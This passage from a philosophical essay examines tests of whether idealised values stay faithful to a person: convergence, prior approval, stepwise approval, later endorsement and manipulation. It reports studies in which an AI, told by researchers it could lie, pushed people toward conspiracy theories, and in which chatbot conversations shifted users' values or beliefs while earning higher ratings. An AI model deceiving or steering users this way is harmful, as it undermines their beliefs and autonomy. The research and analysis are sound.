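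When spread and muddle were too high, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave the question open, consult a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. He also suggested that all three measures should weaken the case for acting more quickly than they weaken the case for holding back. If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand, that may be a poor reason to fill the world with cheesecake, but it is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying what exists. Yudkowsky dropped this rule from the AI's starting design before he finished the essay, because it might make a bad design too hard to replace. It still seems a sensible way for a person to treat advice they don't understand, at least when waiting does little harm.

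Recent critics doubt that agreement among improved people is the right target. *Position* (2026), a paper about what AI should aim at, objects that the proposal is "volitional all the way down", because the standard of correctness is still what humanity would want. It proposes starting with requirements such as accuracy and competence, which people can already check against the world. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a single coherent end point. In a later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky reserves the proposal for designers who are extremely confident they can give an AI complicated goals.

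### The last judge

Even an answer that did well on all three measures might be terrible if the programmers had made a mistake. Yudkowsky therefore considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted on it. The judge could only approve or reject the outcome. A judge who could also ask for changes, or who kept rejecting outcomes until they liked one, would be choosing the future instead of checking it, so Yudkowsky would allow the programmers only about three attempts. Picking one of three outcomes gives them at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the result, while picking one of sixteen would give them up to four.

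Yudkowsky wasn't sure that a judge was a good idea. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Some would be horrified that the federal government had forced every state to end slavery. Even most abolitionists would be repelled by interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake if it led to this. He expects any good future to contain something that would horrify people today, and asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future.

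The judge would need to see the reasoning that led to an outcome as well as the outcome itself. An abolitionist who believed that all people are equal before God might reject interracial marriage at first, but accept it, slowly and unhappily, after seeing that his own principle gave him no grounds to object. A judge who sees only the outcome can't tell whether a shocking result follows from their values or betrays them. They might also approve a pleasant-looking future without noticing that it lacks something they cared about. One person's approval also can't show that the outcome expresses the values of the billions of others who would have to live with it.

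### Whether different routes lead to the same answer

A woman who ranks loyalty above fairness could test her ranking by going back over the arguments in a different order. One could also compare what a person concludes after a month of reading alone with what they conclude after a month of debate. If the answers match, that is evidence that the idealised answer is still the person's own.

A ranking that depended on the order would fail this test, as it should. But convergence can also come from a shared influence. If every route includes time in a bliss machine, every version of the person may come to value bliss above everything else. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith worries that some idea might capture every version of a person on the way to full information, whatever they did to avoid it. Their agreement would then reflect how infectious the idea was, and would be little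 evidence of the person's own values.

Some answers are faithful even though they diverge. Suppose a woman wants to devote her life to a craft and doesn't mind which one. She will become a potter if she visits a pottery first, or a weaver if she visits a weaver first. Either life would fulfil her wish, but anyone who insisted on convergence would have to reject both.

A test also cannot cover every order in which a person might hear the arguments. Five arguments can come in 120 orders, and ten in more than 3.6 million. Even if a person reached the same answer in 20 randomly chosen orders, up to 14% of all orders could still lead to a different answer, at the usual 95% confidence level. A real person can also hear an argument for the first time only once. Researchers can give different people different orders to learn whether order matters on average, but they would need copies of a particular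 person to learn whether it matters for her.

Yudkowsky's proposal needs convergence between people as well as within each of them. In *CEV*, an online discussion of the proposal, one contributor argued that agreement becomes harder the further people's wishes are extrapolated. Another suggested working out what people jointly want now and extrapolating only that. Combining people's wishes before idealising them might give a different result from idealising them first, so the order is another source of path dependence.

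### Approval before the change

A direct test of ratification is to show people a new answer and the reasons for it before their values have changed, and see whether they endorse it. The test suits answers that Yudkowsky would place at a short distance, meaning those people would readily agree with once they were explained.

This test would reject the change in the woman who stopped giving to charity after moving to a wealthy suburb, since there would be no reasons to show her earlier self. Yudkowsky thinks friends should normally go no further than this test allows. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering in one another's lives.

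Fred can also be wrong about his own motives. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, he decides to kill a man called Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include the killing, but places this answer at a medium distance. If someone advised Fred today not to kill Steve and explained why, he might angrily deny hating Steve and reject the advice. The advice would then fail the test even though it follows from a principle he already holds.

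The test can also let through an answer that has nothing to do with the person. In the choice blindness experiments, many participants defended positions they had never taken. People like these might well accept an "idealised" answer that a researcher had invented and supported with plausible reasons. Their approval of an answer is stronger evidence that it is their own if they also reject invented answers supported by reasons of similar quality.

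### Approval of each small step

A person's present approval is of little use for testing answers far removed from their current thinking, because they can't follow the reasons. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a way round this in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. He agreed that many bad procedures would approve of themselves, but hoped to avoid the problem by taking "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". At each stage, the person as they were at that point would decide whether to take the next step.

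This would stop most sudden changes. An altruist deciding whether to enter a bliss machine would see that she was about to change completely, and could refuse. But, as with DePaul's converts, approval of every step doesn't guarantee that the first self would approve of the result. Suppose a doctor believes that she must never treat a clear-headed adult who refuses treatment:

1. A patient asks her to decide for him, and she accepts that patients may hand decisions over to her.
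2. An unconscious patient can't hand anything over, but he would clearly have wanted treatment. She accepts that this is enough.
3. A delirious patient refuses because he thinks the nurses are poisoning him. She accepts that she may treat him, because he would agree if his mind were clear.
4. A clear-headed patient refuses an operation because he greatly overestimates the danger and won't look at the figures. She accepts that she may operate, because he would agree if he believed them.
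5. Another patient knows all the figures but can't imagine enjoying life in a wheelchair. She operates on him against his will, because he would agree if he could imagine it.

Each case resembles the one before it, and each time the doctor has a reason she finds convincing at the time. But at the start of the series, she would have been appalled by the last operation. Only the doctor she had become by the fourth case ratifies the final view. Her first self could have authorised it by agreeing in advance to go wherever small steps led, but she would hardly have agreed to that if she had foreseen the last case.

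*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* lists reflective equilibrium among processes whose criteria for convergence are self-referential. A process of approved steps has the same weakness if it stops once the current self is satisfied with itself, because nothing then compares that self with the self that began the process.

Christiano thought his suggestion would lose its value after a few steps had fixed the most obvious and urgent problems. He also thought that even simple steps involve value judgements, because they can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires. Carlsmith accepted the suggestion as a reasonable procedure to defer to, but his essay describes how hard it is to make every step secure. Each check consists of steps that might themselves be mistaken and need checking, so he imagines an endless army of ghostly versions of himself, each waiting for a supervisor.

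Moving in small steps can also block a change that the person would welcome as a whole. Suppose a man believes that he must attend every family gathering and must never argue about politics there. If he kept attending them all but spoke his mind, there would be a row every week. If he went less often but still kept quiet, he would lose touch with people he had never spoken to honestly. He would refuse either change by itself but gladly make both together. The computer model of reflective equilibrium can get stuck in a similar way because it never changes its theory and its commitments in the same step.

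Letting the first self judge the final result as well as the first step would stop the doctor, but it would also bring back the limits of present approval, which the small steps were meant to overcome.

### Approval afterwards

Some proposals let the later self decide. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat the design of AI systems as a problem of controlling how they change people's preferences over time. One of their five requirements, reflective endorsement, says that an AI may follow a policy only if

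D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole path of events, including how the person's beliefs and preferences develop, and θ_T is the person's preferences at the end. D measures how dissatisfied the person is with that path, judged by those final preferences, and is high if they would rather have taken some other readily available path. The number ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate.

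Asking people later whether they still approve of a choice can reveal regret. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude. They found users who regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Approval at the time would have been a poor guide. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with the potential to distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions received more positive ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues add that the higher ratings could also reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else.

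Later disapproval can be misleading too. If the young Russian's document gives away his estate, the middle-aged man may resent it for the rest of his life. By his final preferences, signing it was a mistake, although it did exactly what the young man valued. The result also depends on when his preferences are assessed, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge. If he becomes a socialist again on his deathbed, the same gift will pass the test.

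The more serious weakness is that later approval is easy to get, as in the case of Deborah, who would be glad of a choice that went against her present values. The test relies only on the approval of the person who has already changed. Suppose, using invented figures, that a change is equally likely to have been learning or drift, and that 95% of people who had learned something would approve afterwards, as would 90% of people whose values had drifted. Approval would then raise the probability of learning from 50% to just 51%, while disapproval would lower it to 33%. Whenever nearly everyone approves afterwards, regret is much more informative than approval.

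*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes an experiment that suggests how a process can lead people to endorse it. Researchers assigned people to 28 days of conversations with an AI, and asked at the start and the end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with an AI or a human. The odds of preferring the AI at the end were about three times as high among people assigned personal topics as among those assigned impersonal ones, after adjustment for initial preferences. They were just over twice as high among people free to talk about anything. Some people may have learned that the AI was a good listener, and others may simply have got used to it. Either way, many would probably now endorse the arrangement, so their endorsement wouldn't show which had happened.

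Besides later approval, Kanwal and Tran require that the AI not increase factual errors that affect people's preferences, and that it not change those preferences too much. They measure this change by comparing the person's expected preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. They limit both the size of this gap at any moment and its total over time. They call the first a limit on speed, but as written it caps how far the person's preferences may move from the baseline, however slowly, which would help with a case like the doctor's.

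However, the formula compares expected preferences, so it overlooks changes that cancel out. An AI that was equally likely to make someone much more selfish or much more generous could leave their expected preferences unchanged. A limit on change can also protect existing bad influences. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when people's existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination.

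### Whether anything would have persuaded them

Carlsmith's test for manipulation is whether a technique could have convinced the person of anything. It concerns the procedure more than the answer, so it is mainly relevant to authorisation. Few people would knowingly endorse a procedure that could have led them to any conclusion its operator chose.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran what amounts to a direct version of this test in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, although on beliefs instead of values. Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI. The researchers had secretly told the AI to argue for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. In the first experiment, with 1,092 participants, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when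 it argued against. The AI was therefore about equally persuasive in both directions, although a fact-checking program rated 91% of the theories false.

Participants' approval did not protect them from deception. On average, those who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the arguments more highly, and found the AI more collaborative, than those who heard the case against. After a second conversation revealed the deception and corrected the false claims, they believed the theory less than they had at the beginning. This suggests that a person asked to approve a change should also see how the arguments were chosen.

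In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief by 4.6 points but could still lower it by 11, so its persuasiveness depended much more on whether the conclusion was true. No comparable requirement is possible for pure questions of value if there is no independent truth about them, although an AI could still be forbidden to lie about relevant facts.

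The test may miss the egoist novel, and it can also wrongly reject a faithful change. Suppose a brilliant barrister, who could argue either side of almost any question, persuades a friend to stop supporting an orphanage by showing him accounts that prove the director is stealing. She might have talked him into something else on another day, but he has still corrected a mistake by his own standards. A fairer test is whether the same reasons would have moved him if someone less eloquent had presented them alongside the best reasons on the other side.

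### Attempts on real and simulated people

Any practical version of these tests has to guide people's reflection without steering them toward particular answers. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a system in which a language model talks with users to help them reflect and put their values into words. Its premise is that reflection turns vague values into definite preferences. If so, the model may influence which preferences form.

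Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, found evidence of such an influence. They had 200 American adults write advice about real people's dilemmas and then fill in a questionnaire about their own values. Before advising on the second of three dilemmas, some participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to support people's thinking without naming values or recommending a decision. The others read a fixed text of considerations written by AI.

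Compared with the readers, people who talked to any of the three models gave more weight to personal concerns such as achievement, and less to concerns about other people and social order. The differences were 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI. A researcher who treated the answers after the conversation as more considered would have mistaken a temporary change in emphasis for a more considered view. Participants' opinions of the models didn't predict how much their answers changed, so someone who distrusts an advisor isn't necessarily less affected by it.

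Simulated people could in principle face the same arguments many times, in different orders and without remembering the last attempt. That is useful only if they change their minds as the real people would. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, tested this with data from 526 American voters who had met for structured discussions in 2019 and read balanced briefings on policy. Afterwards, the voters were 0.21 points less hostile to the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers told five language models to imitate these voters, using 13 facts about each voter, and gave the models the briefings.

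| | Change in hostility to the opposing party |
|---|---|
| Real voters | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the real voters had also talked to one another, and these are no longer leading models. But those caveats don't easily explain why hostility fell by 0.75 points among the voters simulated by GPT-5.1 and by Gemini when Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with articles on subjects like gardening and the history of pasta. That was more than three times the change among the real voters. A simulated idealisation therefore needs a control in which the simulated person reads something irrelevant.

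It also helps to know each person's starting opinion. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 British people for their opinions on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after they read comments from an online debate. Six models imitated each person. When given the person's first opinion, five of the models showed no clear overall bias in predicting the second, though they were still wrong by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. When they had to guess the first opinion from the person's background and personality, all six failed. The simulated opinions also changed more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts.

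Pohl and colleagues warn that long simulations may drift, because each round starts from the simulated opinions of the previous one. Simulating an idealisation in small steps carries the same risk, even if the person would have approved of every real step.

### Twenty answers

Suppose people could be simulated perfectly. A woman answers 20 yes-or-no questions about what matters to her, and two simulated copies of her then each live through a month that she has not experienced. One copy learns nothing relevant during the month, and 3 of its 20 answers change when it answers again. The other studies the facts and hears arguments on all sides, and 7 of its answers change.

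Ordinary wavering would account for about 3 of the 7 changes, leaving 4 for idealisation, but this estimate is very uncertain. If the woman really wavers on a quarter of her answers, a copy that learned nothing would change 3 or fewer about 23% of the time, and 7 or more about 21% of the time. Both results would then be unremarkable, and idealisation might have had no effect. With 200 questions and the same proportions, chance would be a very poor explanation for the difference.

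Even then, the totals wouldn't show which answers idealisation had changed, but running more copies could. If half of the copies that learned nothing say yes to a question, she has no steady answer to it, so a different answer from a copy that studied means little. If all the copies that learned nothing say no and all the copies that studied say yes, the month of study changed her answer, though it might have done so by teaching her something or by replacing her values.

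Approval data can help with that. Researchers could show the real woman each of the 7 changes, with the reasons for it, and ask whether she accepts it. Suppose she agreed beforehand to trust this procedure and then responds as follows.

| What happened | Answers | Preservation | Ratification | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copy corrected a factual mistake, and she accepts this | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
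| The copy gave up one of her ends for a reason she accepts | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The copy gave up one of her ends for a reason she rejects | 1 | No | No | Yes |
| The copy gave up one of her ends for a reason she can't follow | 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Number of faithful changes | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

So 2, 5 or all 7 of the changes are faithful, depending on the standard. The count of 7 would fall to zero if the reason she rejects made her withdraw her trust in the procedure, because none of the changes would then be authorised, including the two corrections of fact.

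The researchers should also check how easily she agrees, and they could do this by including fake changes, like the placebo prompts in the reconsideration experiments. They could reverse 7 of the 13 answers that stayed the same and write equally polished reasons for the reversals. If she accepts 2 of these, she would probably have accepted about 2 of the real changes whatever they were, so her 5 approvals should count as closer to 3. If she accepts 5, her approval shows almost nothing. The copy that studied for a month would presumably approve all 7 real changes, but its approval would add little because it already holds the new values.

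None of this covers the 13 answers that didn't change. The woman and the copy that studied may both say she should look after her elderly father, the woman because she loves him and the copy because a theory of duty requires it. If the love is what she values, idealisation has lost it without changing her answer.
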